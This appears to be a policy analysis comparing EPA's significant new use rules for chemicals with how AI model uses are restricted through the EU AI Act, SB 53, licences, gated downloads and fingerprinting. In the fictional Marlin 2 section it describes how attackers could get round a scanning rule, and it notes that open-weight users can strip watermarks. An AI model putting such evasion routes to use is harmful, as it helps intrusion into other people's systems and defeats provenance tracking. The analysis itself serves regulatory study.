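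The regulator would then have to show that nobody had begun a use, which is very hard. The developer of a hosted model could search its logs, but it may have deleted the old ones, and a request to check a server for flaws rarely states who owns the server. Open-weight models have no central logs. A comment period would help the regulator's opponents more than the regulator, since a trade association that dislikes the rule needs only one member who can truthfully say they have used a model that way for months. Users could also invent a history of use. A chemical company that claims an old use can usually support the claim with invoices and shipping records, but an individual AI user might offer only a screenshot.

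A model's abilities can go unnoticed, as the PFAS from Inhance's process did for decades. A model may have an ability from the day its training ends, but testers may find it only a year later. Under EPA's definition, use of the ability would count as new when testers found it. Under the Fifth Circuit's, it would count as new only if nobody had already used the ability. Someone might have done so without testers knowing, because attackers do not publish their methods.

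Congress could avoid much of this by defining "new" itself, as it did for dietary supplements in 1994. An ingredient is new if nobody marketed it in the United States as a dietary ingredient before 15 October 1994, and a seller generally has to notify the Food and Drug Administration 75 days before selling a supplement that contains one. No official list existed at the time, so companies have to find old catalogues and invoices to show that an ingredient is old enough. An AI statute could put the burden of proof on the user in the same way. It could also exempt individual users instead of uses, so that a use already tried by a hundred people would still count as new for everyone else.

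Listing the restricted uses on the day a developer releases the model would help even more, because hardly anyone would have had a chance to begin them. But the regulator would have to guess in advance which uses matter, and the most important ones may be uses nobody has thought of.

### Four ways to define a new use

A regulator could define a use by its field, such as medicine, hiring or running a power grid. Businesses know what field they are in, so they can tell whether a rule applies to them. But people use a general model in almost every field within days of its release, so few fields would count as new. A single field also covers very different uses. Medicine, for example, includes both a dentist who has a model write appointment reminders and a hospital that has it set drug doses.

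Another approach is to wait until tests show that a model has a certain ability, such as breaking into a standard set of practice networks without help. Abilities can be measured, and only the developer or a government laboratory has to run the tests. But an ability is a poor definition of a use, because a harmless customer who had changed nothing could have to file a notice after a laboratory published a score. The score also depends on the scaffolding and the amount of computing that the testers chose, and experts can disagree about what a demonstration proves, as Amazon and Anthropic did over Fable 5. Test results are more useful for deciding when to write a rule.

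Defining a use by the model's tools and access is more promising. A person gives a model a command line, a company's email account or control of laboratory equipment on a particular day, and doing so often leaves a record. This definition also comes closest to the chemical statute, where the factors concern exposure. A model that can only write text for a person to read can affect less than the same model with the power to send payments. But millions of programmers already connect models to command lines for ordinary work, so the tool alone is a poor guide to the danger. A person can also get around the rule by copying the model's suggested commands into another window and running them.

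The last option is to define a use by the harm it causes, such as extortion or a power cut. This would leave harmless users alone. But an extortionist will not file a notice 90 days in advance, and a rule that applies only after the damage is just a penalty, usually for something that is already a crime. Waiting for harm also means discovering the use late. EPA learned about Inhance's process only after PFAS had got into the insecticide.

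The best definition of a new use probably combines a tool with a fact about the situation that the user can check, such as whether a computer's owner has agreed to the work. Users know whether they have permission, even if nobody else can see what they intend.

### What sets off the existing AI rules

Article 25 of the EU AI Act is the closest thing in current AI law to a significant new use rule. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which it identifies by purpose, in a list covering eight areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Suppose a recruitment agency sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants. This changes the system's intended purpose to one on the list, so Article 25 makes the agency the provider of a high-risk system. The agency then has to manage the risks, write technical documentation and assess whether the system complies, much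 as if it had built the system itself. It usually does that assessment on its own and, unlike a company filing a SNUN, does not wait for an official to agree.

The European Commission can also add uses to the list under Article 7 if they fall within the eight areas and are at least as risky as the uses already listed. It considers how widely people already use such systems and what harm they have done. Ongoing use is therefore a reason to act under Article 7 but an obstacle under TSCA. However, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the start date for these duties.

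The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for developers of the most powerful models. Developers who sign it must update their report on a model's risks when they have good reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, serious incidents and a material change in how people use the model. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the update before releasing the changed version. This is the only one of these rules that covers nearly everything that can go wrong after release. But it depends on the developer noticing the change, and it puts no duty on the person who found the new use.

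California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly about changed models. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report stating the intended uses when it releases such a model or a "substantially modified" version. It need not publish a new report when customers find other uses. The largest developers must also explain how they decide what counts as a substantial modification, so in practice they set the definition themselves. Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, to the state within 15 days of discovering them.

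| Rule | What sets it off | Changed use? | Changed model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Somebody gives a system a purpose on the high-risk list | Yes | Not necessary |
| EU AI Act, Article 7 | The Commission adds a use to the list | Yes, including old uses | No |
| EU code of practice | The developer has reason to doubt its own safety case | Yes, if the developer finds out | Yes |
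| SB 53 report | The developer releases a new or substantially modified model | No | Yes |
| SB 53 incident notice | A critical safety incident happens | Only after the incident | Only after the incident |

None of these rules makes a user notify an agency and wait for its decision. They also wouldn't reliably catch a person who uses an unchanged model to look for security holes in other people's computers. That purpose isn't on the EU list, and SB 53 would require a report to the state only if the use led to a critical incident.

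### A specimen rule

In this fictional example, a developer releases a model called Marlin 2 in February 2026. The model can write code, browse the web and run commands. An agency proposes the following rule for it on 1 March 2027.

1. This rule covers Marlin 2 and any copy of it that somebody has trained further.
2. It is a significant new use to have Marlin 2 look for security flaws in a computer system by sending commands or network traffic to that system, unless the user owns the system or has the owner's written permission. A public invitation to test a system counts as permission.
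3. Nobody may begin this use without notifying the agency at least 90 days ahead and receiving its decision.
4. A person who was lawfully doing this on 1 March 2027 may continue. That person must send the agency dated records within 60 days after the rule takes effect, and must file a notice before adding a new tool or a new kind of target.
5. This rule does not permit anything that another law forbids.

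Unlike the chemical rules, paragraph 4 protects existing users without opening the use to everybody. The agency would need a new statute to do that.

The rule would not affect most defenders. A hospital's security engineer could still have Marlin 2 attack the hospital's own network, and so could a contractor with a signed agreement. But the rule would hinder a volunteer who hears that criminals are breaking into a common brand of router and wants to use Marlin 2 to find out which water utilities still have it, so that she can warn them. She doesn't own those routers, asking every utility for permission would take weeks, and ninety days would be too long to wait. The agency could fix this by exempting scans that only read what a device openly reports about itself, such as its software version, and make no attempt to get in.

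An attacker will not file a notice. He will type that the server belongs to his employer, and Marlin 2 cannot check this. The developer could ask for proof, just as companies that issue security certificates for websites ask an applicant to place a particular file on the site. That would stop some attackers, but an attacker could get round the rule more easily by finding out what software the target runs, installing it on his own laptop and having Marlin 2 search it for flaws. Paragraph 2 doesn't apply because he owns the laptop. He can then break into the real target by hand. If the agency extended the rule to any software the user did not write, it would cover nearly every programmer who checks a free code library before relying on it.

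The third user is a university researcher who has had Marlin 2 scan town governments' websites since June 2026 and emails the towns when it finds something out of date. Under paragraph 4 she can continue, as long as she kept records. An agency that had to follow the Fifth Circuit's reading of TSCA could not make that exception. Her scans would make the use ongoing, so the agency would have to leave it out of the rule for everyone, including the attacker.

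The word "lawfully" is still a problem for her. US law prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and lawyers disagree about how far that covers scanning. The agency would have to settle the question before it could say who is exempt, and a cautious researcher might prefer to stop rather than send a regulator evidence of what she has been doing and when.

The developer will probably release Marlin 3 before any of this is resolved. Paragraph 1 doesn't cover Marlin 3, so the researcher and the attacker can both switch to it. The agency could propose a second rule, but by then people would already be using Marlin 3 on strangers' servers.

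## Passing the restriction on to downstream users

The company that puts a chemical to a new use is often a customer of the company that makes it. A maker of the detergent surfactant might sell it to a soap bottler, a wholesaler and a paint manufacturer, and only the paint manufacturer would be starting a use that the SNUR lists. EPA therefore makes each supplier responsible for telling its own customers about the rule. AI developers try to do something similar through their model licences.

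### What a chemical supplier has to do

The duty appears in section 721.5 of the federal regulations, among eCFR's *General Provisions*, which the government publishes online. A company that makes, imports or processes a listed chemical and sells it on must file a SNUN itself, unless it can document at least one of these facts about each direct customer:

- The company told the customer in writing which rule covers the chemical and which uses the rule lists.
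- The customer already knows about the rule.
- The customer can't carry out any of the listed uses.

Nearly every supplier will prefer to write the letter, because filing a notice costs a large company about $45,000. But if the supplier knows at the time of sale that the customer plans a listed use and doesn't intend to file, the letter isn't enough and the supplier must file a notice itself.

If the supplier sends the letter but later learns that the paint manufacturer has been putting the surfactant in paint anyway, it has 15 working days to tell the customer and EPA's enforcement staff in writing that the customer is breaking the rule. The customer then has 15 working days to state in writing that it understands the rule and won't engage in the listed use, and the supplier must send EPA a copy of the statement. If all of this happens, the supplier can keep supplying the customer. Otherwise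 it has to stop and file a notice for the use.

If the paint manufacturer breaks its promise, the supplier must stop deliveries immediately. Deliveries can resume once either company has filed a notice and the review period has ended. The manufacturer has a reason to keep its promise because it will need more surfactant next month.

The weak point is that these steps depend on what the supplier knows, and section 721.5 doesn't require suppliers to inspect or question anyone. A supplier has a reason not to ask what a customer will use the chemical for, because the answer may oblige it to report a good customer.

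The letters can also stop partway down the supply chain. The soap bottler processes the surfactant by mixing it into detergent, so it has the same duty to its own customers. But a wholesaler that resells unopened drums seems to be neither a manufacturer nor a processor, so its customers may never get a letter. The duty also usually ends once the chemical is part of a finished article such as a painted chair.

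A company that never got a letter may not have to file. A processor is exempt if it can document that it doesn't know the chemical's specific identity and doesn't know that EPA has listed it. But a business breaks the law if it uses a chemical commercially when it had reason to know that somebody made or processed it illegally.

EPA can require manufacturers and processors to record the name and address of every direct customer, with the date and quantity of each sale, so that the chemical can be traced through the supply chain. They must keep these records for five years, according to eCFR's *Recordkeeping requirements*. Each company records only its own customers, so an inspector has to follow the chemical from one company to the next.

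Under a research exemption, a laboratory can try a listed use in small quantities without filing, as long as a technically qualified person does or supervises the work. The supplier has to tell the laboratory in writing that the chemical is for research only.

### Imports, exports and secret chemicals

TSCA treats importers as manufacturers, so they have the same duties and must also certify each shipment. Importers sometimes don't know what is in a mixture. eCFR's *Chemical Imports and Exports* advises them to ask the foreign manufacturer, which may at least be able to confirm that the contents comply. If the shipment turns out to be illegal, an importer with records of a good-faith effort may get a smaller penalty or none. Customs officers refuse entry to shipments without a certification and can hold any they have reasonable grounds to suspect.

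Exports face much lighter rules. A company that makes a listed chemical solely for export, and labels it that way, doesn't have to file a SNUN. It must still send EPA the one-time export notice for each country. No notice is needed for mixtures containing less than 1% of the chemical, or less than 0.1% if the chemical may cause cancer. When EPA gets the first export notice for a chemical, it has five working days to send the foreign government a summary and a copy of the US rule. The foreign buyer doesn't have to agree to anything, and its government can ignore the information.

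Companies can keep parts of a SNUR secret, including a limit on production volume, according to EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2026). A business that asks EPA whether such a rule covers its chemical must send the exact identity, a signed statement that it intends to make or process the chemical, a description of its research so far, an elemental analysis, and a laboratory measurement such as an infrared spectrum. A supplier that won't reveal the identity to its customer can send it straight to EPA. EPA must answer within 30 days of getting a complete request.

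EPA expects about 183 inquiries of this kind a year, including those from companies asking whether a chemical is new. Its estimates in *TSCA Section 5 Premanufacture Review of New Chemical Substances* average about 34 hours and $3,000 per inquiry. That is a lot of effort to find out whether a rule applies, but the business gets a definite answer.

### Licences that forbid uses

Agency rules don't restrict how people use most open-weight models, so developers rely on licences instead. A behavioural-use licence lets people copy and use a model on condition that they avoid certain uses, and it usually requires them to pass the same limits on to anyone who gets the model from them.

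McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, studied a website that generates these licences from a menu of ten compulsory prohibitions and 15 optional ones. People used the site to write 308 licences in 14 months. They often chose to forbid disinformation, but were less likely to choose the clauses on warfare and on activities that could cause death or injury. The researchers suspect people found it hard to imagine a text generator causing those harms. That assumption was reasonable for a chatbot but is much less safe for a model that can run commands on a computer.

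Different developers forbid similar uses. The policies for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma both prohibit using the model to help people harass or bully others, and the licence for BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project, has a similar ban. These restrictions mostly ban harmful purposes, whereas SNURs usually list facts that an inspector can check, such as a concentration or a missing respirator.

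These licences also generally have no equivalent of a SNUN, so someone who wants to use a model in a way its licence forbids has no standard way to ask for permission. Developers sometimes make exceptions. In November 2024 Meta made Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors, although its policy prohibits military use. As with a SNUN, the permission covered only specific users.

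### Passing on the terms, and ending them

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) note in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* that the Gemma terms required anyone who shared the model, or a model derived from it, to give the recipient a copy of the agreement. The Llama 3.1 licence has a similar requirement. These clauses work like the supplier's letter in section 721.5, except that the developer imposes the duty instead of the government.

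Many licences also let the developer respond to a breach. Meta can end a user's Llama licence, and the user must then delete the model. Google's terms for Gemma reserve a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". This right has little practical effect on a downloaded model, because the model can run without connecting to Google.

Updates matter because people may discover a dangerous use after release. The 2022 licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, calls for users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But a person who wants to misuse the model can keep the old version, and a well-meaning user may never hear about the new one.

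| Model | Where the forbidden uses are | What people must pass on with a copy | What the developer can do after a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | A policy that forms part of the licence | The licence | End the licence and require deletion |
| Gemma 3 (Google, 2025) | A separate policy that the terms refer to | The terms, including the restrictions | End the agreement or restrict use |
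| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | An attachment to the licence | The restrictions | Restrict use |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | None | The MIT licence notice | Nothing specific to harmful uses |
| Qwen models under Apache 2.0 (Alibaba) | A separate policy that the licence doesn't mention | The Apache licence | Nothing specific to harmful uses |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard open-source licences that let people use software for any purpose. The table shows that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, moved from its own restrictive licence to the MIT licence within a month. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's full-size models as still under its own licence, but that isn't true of R1. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in 2025 under a modified MIT licence. The added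 condition requires very large commercial products to display the model's name and doesn't concern harmful uses.

Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen but releases most of the models under Apache 2.0, which already gives users the rights that the policy is meant to limit. Chae and colleagues point out that neither the licence nor the models' pages mention the policy, so someone could download Qwen without knowing the policy exists.

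### How many models have restrictions

McDuff and colleagues examined about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing them, and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. They found behavioural-use licences on 12.1% of models and open-source licences on 61.5%. These percentages must refer to the licensed models, since 61.5% of 1.7 million is more than the number with any licence. About 79,000 models therefore had use restrictions, less than 5% of those examined.

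Another count from spring 2025 is higher. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found about 115,000 models with licences written specifically for machine learning, or 19% of the models in their licence table. The two teams probably included different licences. Both counts give a model that nobody downloads the same weight as a very popular one.

Chae and colleagues looked only at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found an acceptable-use policy, meaning a list of forbidden uses, for 106 (21%). That count excludes 96 Qwen models because their pages don't mention Alibaba's policy. At least 61% of the 500 had permissive open-source licences. Use restrictions are therefore more common among popular models, but the majority still don't have them.

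### Where the restrictions get lost

Laufer and colleagues studied what happens to a licence when someone adapts a model. They collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and built family trees from the parent models that uploaders had named. They then compared licences across 320,065 parent-child links. The child's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of them.

Most changes were from restrictive licences to looser ones. Models derived from Gemma, for example, switched most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which forbids harmful uses. One exception is the Llama 3.3 licence, which came after MIT in the order of licences that best fitted the changes. Some changes replaced one restrictive licence with another, so at most 15% of all links could have lost their use restrictions. The share could be higher among models whose parents had restrictions.

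The model card, the description that accompanies a model, was also about half as long on average for the child as for the parent. About 30% of the derived models had cards containing "automatically generated" or a similar phrase. An uploader who accepts an automatic description may never think about the parent's forbidden uses.

Most of the loss seems to happen later, when programmers build models into applications. Jewitt and colleagues searched Python code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software, for the names of 9,112 popular Hugging Face models. They kept only the programs that ran a model and didn't just mention it in a comment, which left about 136,000 software projects using 6,999 models.

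The researchers compared the licences of the models with those of the projects. Among projects using models with machine-learning licences, only 0.4% had a licence of the same type. Of the 362,424 links they examined, 35.5% appeared to conflict with the model's licence. In 85% of those conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the project had a permissive one.

The 35.5% conflict rate is less certain than it looks. Jewitt and colleagues used their own table of which licences are compatible, and the rate fell to 3.2% and 1.1% when they repeated the comparison with two other tables. They argue, fairly, that those tables are for ordinary software and miss restrictions such as a ban on military use. But many of the projects probably don't contain a copy of the model, only a line of code that downloads it from Hugging Face when the program runs. The original licence is still there,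 so putting an MIT licence on the surrounding code doesn't necessarily break the model's terms.

The 0.4% figure is better evidence on whether users receive notice of the restrictions. The researchers looked for every licence inside each project, and hardly any project included one that would have told its users about the restrictions. Someone who installs the application might not know they exist.

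Carelessness is probably the main cause. Jewitt and colleagues calculated that a different choice of licence would have fixed 86% of the conflicts, which they attribute to convenience, limited knowledge of licensing and website defaults. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers value openness more than they fear legal action. Changing the licence wouldn't help someone who secretly wanted to misuse the model, since they could ignore the original.

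Some of this would be easy to fix. Uploaders to Hugging Face often name the parent model, so the site could automatically copy the parent's restrictions to the new model's page. Lawmakers could also penalise people who drop the terms. Section 721.5 does this for chemicals by requiring suppliers who can't prove they gave notice to file a SNUN.

Applications that use a hosted model don't have the same problem, because each request goes to the developer's servers and the developer can close the account that sent it. This is true even when the application has a permissive licence, as 81.5% of the projects using proprietary hosted services did in a preliminary count by Jewitt and colleagues.

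### Whether the terms are enforceable

Even users who receive the terms may not be bound by them. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), argue that the terms rest on weak legal ground, starting with copyright. People need a licence to copy a novel because its author has the exclusive right to copy it. If nobody owns the copyright in a model's weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and breaking the conditions of the licence isn't copyright infringement.

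Copyright may well not protect model weights. US law requires a human author, and a computer sets the weights automatically during training. Developers could reply that people choose the training data and design the process. Chae and colleagues also think weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, but note that there is no settled precedent.

This makes it risky to borrow the licensing approach of ordinary open-source software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court allowed the author of free model-railway software to use copyright law to enforce the conditions of its licence. That was possible because a person had written the software, so there was a copyright to enforce.

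Developers can instead rely on contract law, which requires agreement but not copyright. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the court held that people who downloaded free software hadn't agreed to licence terms they could see only by scrolling down past the download button. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), another court reached a similar result about terms linked at the bottom of each web page. A model's usage policy on a separate website looks a lot like the terms in these cases, and Alibaba's policy for Qwen is even harder to find.

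Henderson and Lemley also warn that federal copyright law can override a state contract claim if the contract protects the same rights as copyright. Appeals courts disagree about when this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a CD-ROM of telephone listings licensed only for non-commercial use, then sold access to the listings online. The court assumed that the listings were not protected by copyright but enforced the licence anyway. In 2022, a different appeals court rejected a contract claim by Genius, a lyrics website, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions. A ban on using a model for harassment seems less likely to be overridden than a ban on copying its answers, because copyright law does not regulate harassment.

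*ProCD* is the best precedent for developers, but in that case Judge Frank Easterbrook also wrote that somebody who found a copy of the disc in the street wouldn't be bound by the licence. The licence studies suggest that people often get AI models without the original licence. If a hobbyist reposts a Gemma model with an MIT licence, the next person to download it may never have agreed to Google's terms, and copyright may not protect the model either.

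Henderson and Lemley found that companies had, at the time, suspended users' accounts but hadn't sought damages or a court order to enforce the terms. The restrictions may still influence a hospital or a bank, whose lawyers don't want to be the test case. But they do little to stop a person who has no lawyers and doesn't expect a lawsuit.

Henderson and Lemley want legislators to decide which uses of AI to prohibit, partly because private terms can also stop honest research and competition. Chae and colleagues would rather fix the private system by standardising the lists of forbidden uses and writing new licences for open weights. Better licences would help with users who agree to them, but Henderson and Lemley are more persuasive about users who don't. A SNUR binds the paint manufacturer even if it never signed anything, because Congress gave EPA the power to make the rule. An AI statute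 could bind users in the same way, so the notice passed from one user to the next would only have to inform them, not get their agreement.

### Model fingerprints

A chemist can identify a substance in an unmarked drum by measuring its infrared spectrum. The closest equivalent for AI is fingerprinting, which helps a developer show that somebody else's model comes from its own. Before release, the developer can train its model to give a strange answer to a secret question, such as replying "the ferry leaves at noon" to a particular string of nonsense words. If a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer, it is probably running a copy or a descendant of that model. Other methods compare the models' weights, or patterns in the text they produce.

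Fingerprinting could help restore some of the lost licences. Laufer and colleagues had to rely on uploaders to name a model's parent, while a fingerprint could reveal a parent that the uploader had left out. The fingerprint would have to survive fine-tuning and other changes. The developer would also need either the weights or a way to query the suspect model, so it could not check a private copy on someone's laptop.

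Even with a perfect match, the developer learns only that a chatbot is running its model, not whether customers are asking it for recipes or planning fraud. McDuff and colleagues make the same point about code-scanning software, which can find a restricted model in a program but may not show what the program does with it.

They also suggest watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns in a model's text. The program that chooses each word favours certain words according to a secret key, and the developer can later check a document for the pattern. This could link an extortion letter to a model, which is closer to evidence of use. But anyone who runs open weights also runs that program, and can replace it with one that adds no watermark.

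McDuff and colleagues conclude that good tools for tracking whether people obey licence terms are severely lacking. They suggest a public place to report violations, and warn that developers without better tools may try to make their models bad at certain subjects. Such a model would protect against misuse whether or not people read the licence, but would also be less useful to honest researchers in those subjects.

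### Gated downloads

A gated download makes people log in and accept conditions before they can get the weights. Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, uses one on Hugging Face. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* that the gate records each person's agreement to an acceptable-use policy and gives the project a way to send updates to people who deploy the model.

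The download gate fixes part of the contract problem. The people in *Specht* could download the software without seeing the terms, but someone who downloads Apertus has to accept its terms first. The gate also creates a record like a chemical supplier's customer list, with an account and a date for each download. If researchers discover a dangerous use a year after release, the project can write to everyone on the list.

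The record doesn't prove much beyond that. An account can belong to someone using a false name, and agreeing to a policy doesn't show that the user follows it. One download might also supply a whole company, or the person who downloaded the model might never run it.

Apertus has the same conflict as Qwen. Its weights are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and share them, so a person who clicked through the gate could argue that the licence already gave them the right to do what the policy forbids. They can also post a copy on a site without a gate, where the next person can download it without agreeing to anything or joining the list. A developer could avoid the conflict by putting the restrictions in the licence itself, as Meta does. People could still post copies on other sites, though, and removing a copy would depend on whoever runs the site.

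### A pass-on duty for Marlin 2

The specimen rule for the fictional Marlin 2 told users which activity they had to ask about, but it didn't tell anybody to pass the message on. Suppose the developer published the model's weights through a gated download, and the agency now adds a paragraph based on section 721.5:

6. Anyone who gives another person Marlin 2, or a copy that somebody has trained further, must tell that person about this rule in writing and keep proof for five years. Anyone who learns that a recipient is breaking the rule must tell the agency within 15 working days and stop supplying that recipient.

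The developer can comply fairly easily by emailing the 40,000 accounts on its download list. Some messages bounce and many people ignore the rest, but the developer has its proof. A company that sells a customised version of Marlin 2 to banks can also comply, because it has contracts with its customers and knows how to contact them.

A hobbyist has compressed Marlin 2 to fit on a laptop and posted it under a new name, with an MIT licence and no gate. Paragraph 6 makes her a supplier. She could put a warning on the download page, but she can't prove that any particular person read it, and she doesn't know who downloaded the model last year. To comply in future, she would need to add a gate or take the model down. If she got her own copy from someone else, she may not know about the rule.

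A programmer has written an application that downloads the hobbyist's version automatically. The agency would have to decide whether he "gives" the model to his users, since his software only tells their computers where to get it. If he doesn't, most of the applications in Jewitt and colleagues' study would probably fall outside a similar rule. If the agency decides that he does, thousands of programmers would have to notify people they have never met about models that the programmers themselves may know only by their new names.

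Paragraph 2 of the rule would still apply to a person who uses the application to probe a stranger's server. He could say, perhaps truthfully, that he didn't know the application contained Marlin 2. EPA's regulations excuse a chemical processor who can document such ignorance, and the Fifth Circuit protected Inhance partly because the company had no fair warning. The agency could limit the excuse to people who had no reason to know, but it would then have to prove what each person had seen.

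The power to stop supplying would also be much weaker than it is for chemicals, because someone who has downloaded Marlin 2 doesn't need another delivery. The developer could refuse him the next version, which might matter to a business but not to someone who already has what he needs.

Paragraph 6 would probably most help companies that want to obey the rule but can't currently tell which model is inside the software they buy. A hospital could ask its supplier for the notice, just as a factory asks for a safety data sheet, and refuse to buy any product without one.

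## How well the chemical rules have been enforced

By September 2008, EPA had issued 1,415 SNURs and put 1,432 chemicals under consent orders, according to *EPA Needs a Coordinated Plan to Oversee Its Toxic Substances Control Act* (2010), a report by EPA's Office of Inspector General, an independent watchdog inside the agency. EPA has written many more rules since then, but it knows little about how many companies obey them.

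### Many rules and few notices

EPA's latest running totals are ten years old. *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* gives 1,729 consent orders and 1,557 SNURs that followed the review of a new chemical. Adding the 483 SNURs that EPA issued between October 2012 and June 2016 to its 2008 total gives nearly 1,900, so EPA must have counted SNURs differently in 2008. EPA has continued to issue SNURs since 2016. *Recent Activities for the New Chemicals Program* lists six batches of final rules between January and November 2025, and AIHA (2025), an association of workplace-health specialists, counted 89 more substances in rules that EPA proposed in a single week that November.

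Only 764 of the SNURs issued by 2016 had followed a consent order, which suggests that more than half of the orders bound only one company. This matters less when nobody has started making the chemical, because it still counts as new and a competitor would have to file its own premanufacture notice. Companies had notified EPA of 40,151 new chemicals but had reported starting production of only 14,206.

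EPA received 56 significant new use notices (SNUNs) between 1979 and June 2016, 50 of them after September 2009. Either companies filed only six notices in the first thirty years or EPA's early count missed some. EPA received another 100 between the 2016 amendments and 1 April 2025, though a few may appear in both counts. The total is roughly 150 notices in 45 years, for well over 1,500 rules.

Companies may have filed so few notices because the rules deter them, because they ignore the rules, or because some of the listed uses have no commercial appeal. Many SNURs also list the absence of a safeguard as the new use, so a company that buys the specified respirators and stays under the concentration limit does not have to file a notice.

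The best way to find out how many companies ignore the rules would be to inspect a random sample of businesses that handle listed chemicals. A cheaper check would use the reports that large manufacturers and importers must file every four years on how much of each chemical they handle and how their customers use it. EPA could search these reports for listed uses that nobody had filed a notice for. To measure deterrence, it could contact companies that asked whether a SNUR covered their plan but never filed a notice, and ask them why.

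EPA doesn't seem to have done any of this systematically. The Inspector General found that the staff who review new chemicals got no convincing feedback on whether industry complied with the resulting restrictions. Companies facing regulatory action had withdrawn 2,082 premanufacture notices by 2016, which is a little evidence of deterrence. But a company that files a notice has already decided to deal with EPA, so we can't learn anything from those withdrawals about companies that never file.

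### Fifty-six inspections

One EPA office writes the rules for new chemicals, and another, the Office of Enforcement and Compliance Assurance, checks that companies follow them. The Inspector General's 2010 evaluation described this oversight as a low priority with too few resources for the work. EPA carried out 114 inspections under the core parts of TSCA in fiscal year 2005 but only 56 in fiscal year 2008. These inspections covered SNURs and several other kinds of requirement.

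EPA estimated that hundreds of thousands of businesses were subject to the law. At the 2008 rate, visiting 200,000 businesses once each would have taken more than 3,500 years. Most probably handled nothing that needed inspecting, so a small team could have done a lot by choosing its targets well. But EPA had no complete list of manufacturers and importers, although its operations manual required one. Inspectors also believed that importers were more likely to break the rules, and the number of importers was growing.

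EPA divides the country into ten regions, and only three had taken responsibility for these inspections, each with the equivalent of one full-time inspector. Until shortly before the evaluation, two people in Denver had covered the other seven. Region 6, which includes Texas, has many chemical manufacturers, and Region 9, which includes California, has large ports. Neither had any TSCA inspectors, and headquarters didn't tell them when it inspected a company in their area.

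Enforcement of TSCA was limited largely because EPA's enforcement office favoured the cases that would bring in the largest fines over those that would most reduce people's exposure to chemicals. The acting head of the branch responsible for TSCA told evaluators that it was hard to compete for staff with programmes that assessed fines of $10 million. Small fines led to few inspectors, who found few violations to fine. EPA completed 193 enforcement actions under core TSCA between 1996 and 2008, about 15 a year.

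In 2005 DuPont agreed to a settlement that the Inspector General put at $10.5 million, then the largest under TSCA, over its failure between 1981 and 2001 to report information about a chemical's risks. EPA got the evidence from a lawyer working on a class action for residents of Ohio and West Virginia, not from its own inspectors. They had been concentrating on smaller firms, on the assumption that large ones knew the rules and were more inclined to follow them.

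EPA agreed with the recommendations, which included a national enforcement plan and a list of companies to target. The inspection counts are 18 years old, so they are a poor guide to what EPA does today. More recently, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023) found that the review division had too few people to finish reviews on time or to complete its own written procedures.

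### GenX

EPA's oversight of GenX is better documented than its oversight of any SNUR, though the main restriction on GenX was a consent order. GenX is the trade name of a technology that DuPont developed to replace PFOA in making non-stick plastics, and people also use the name for the PFAS involved. DuPont notified EPA of two of these chemicals in 2008. EPA concluded that it had too little information to evaluate them, that they might present an unreasonable risk and that substantial quantities would probably reach the environment.

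The 2009 consent order let DuPont make the chemicals, including at its Fayetteville Works plant beside the Cape Fear River in North Carolina. It required DuPont to capture or recycle 99% of what its processes would otherwise release into air and water, protect its workers, and run tests. Chemours took over DuPont's rights and duties in 2015.

For eight years, EPA monitored compliance with the order by reading what the company sent. Staff tracked the required tests in a spreadsheet and knew of no problems with them. In June 2017, local news outlets reported that GenX was in the river. EPA headquarters asked Region 4, its southeastern office, to inspect the plant, and inspectors arrived on 28 June for the agency's first TSCA compliance inspection there. The regional staff hadn't known that the order existed until headquarters asked them to go.

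The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Toxic Substances Control Act Consent Orders Need Better Coordination* (2020) blamed poor communication between offices. The officials who negotiated the order never consulted the enforcement office about the 99% requirement, which that office would have to check. They also could not identify a policy that set out who was responsible for getting orders to the regions. This should have been an easy case to inspect, because EPA had signed the order and knew the company, the building and the chemical.

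EPA sent Chemours a notice of violation in February 2019, but the notice didn't list any breach of the 2009 order at Fayetteville. The law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell reported that EPA accused the company of failing to control releases as the order required and of breaking a SNUR that required an enclosed process for making GenX compounds. The alleged breach of the order was presumably at the other plant EPA had inspected, Washington Works in West Virginia. Dalesio (2019), in *EPA hits chemical maker for not notifying on new compounds*, reported for the Associated Press that EPA also accused Chemours of withholding information about when it learned that GenX had contaminated wells near the two plants. EPA could have assessed penalties then but chose not to.

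Earlier inspections might not have kept GenX out of the river. Chemours told North Carolina officials in 2017 that the GenX there was a by-product of a different process, which the plant had run since 1980. The order also allowed the company to release 1% of what its processes generated. An inspector who visited in 2010 might have found that the river was polluted even though the company was complying with the order, and EPA could then have changed the order seven years sooner.

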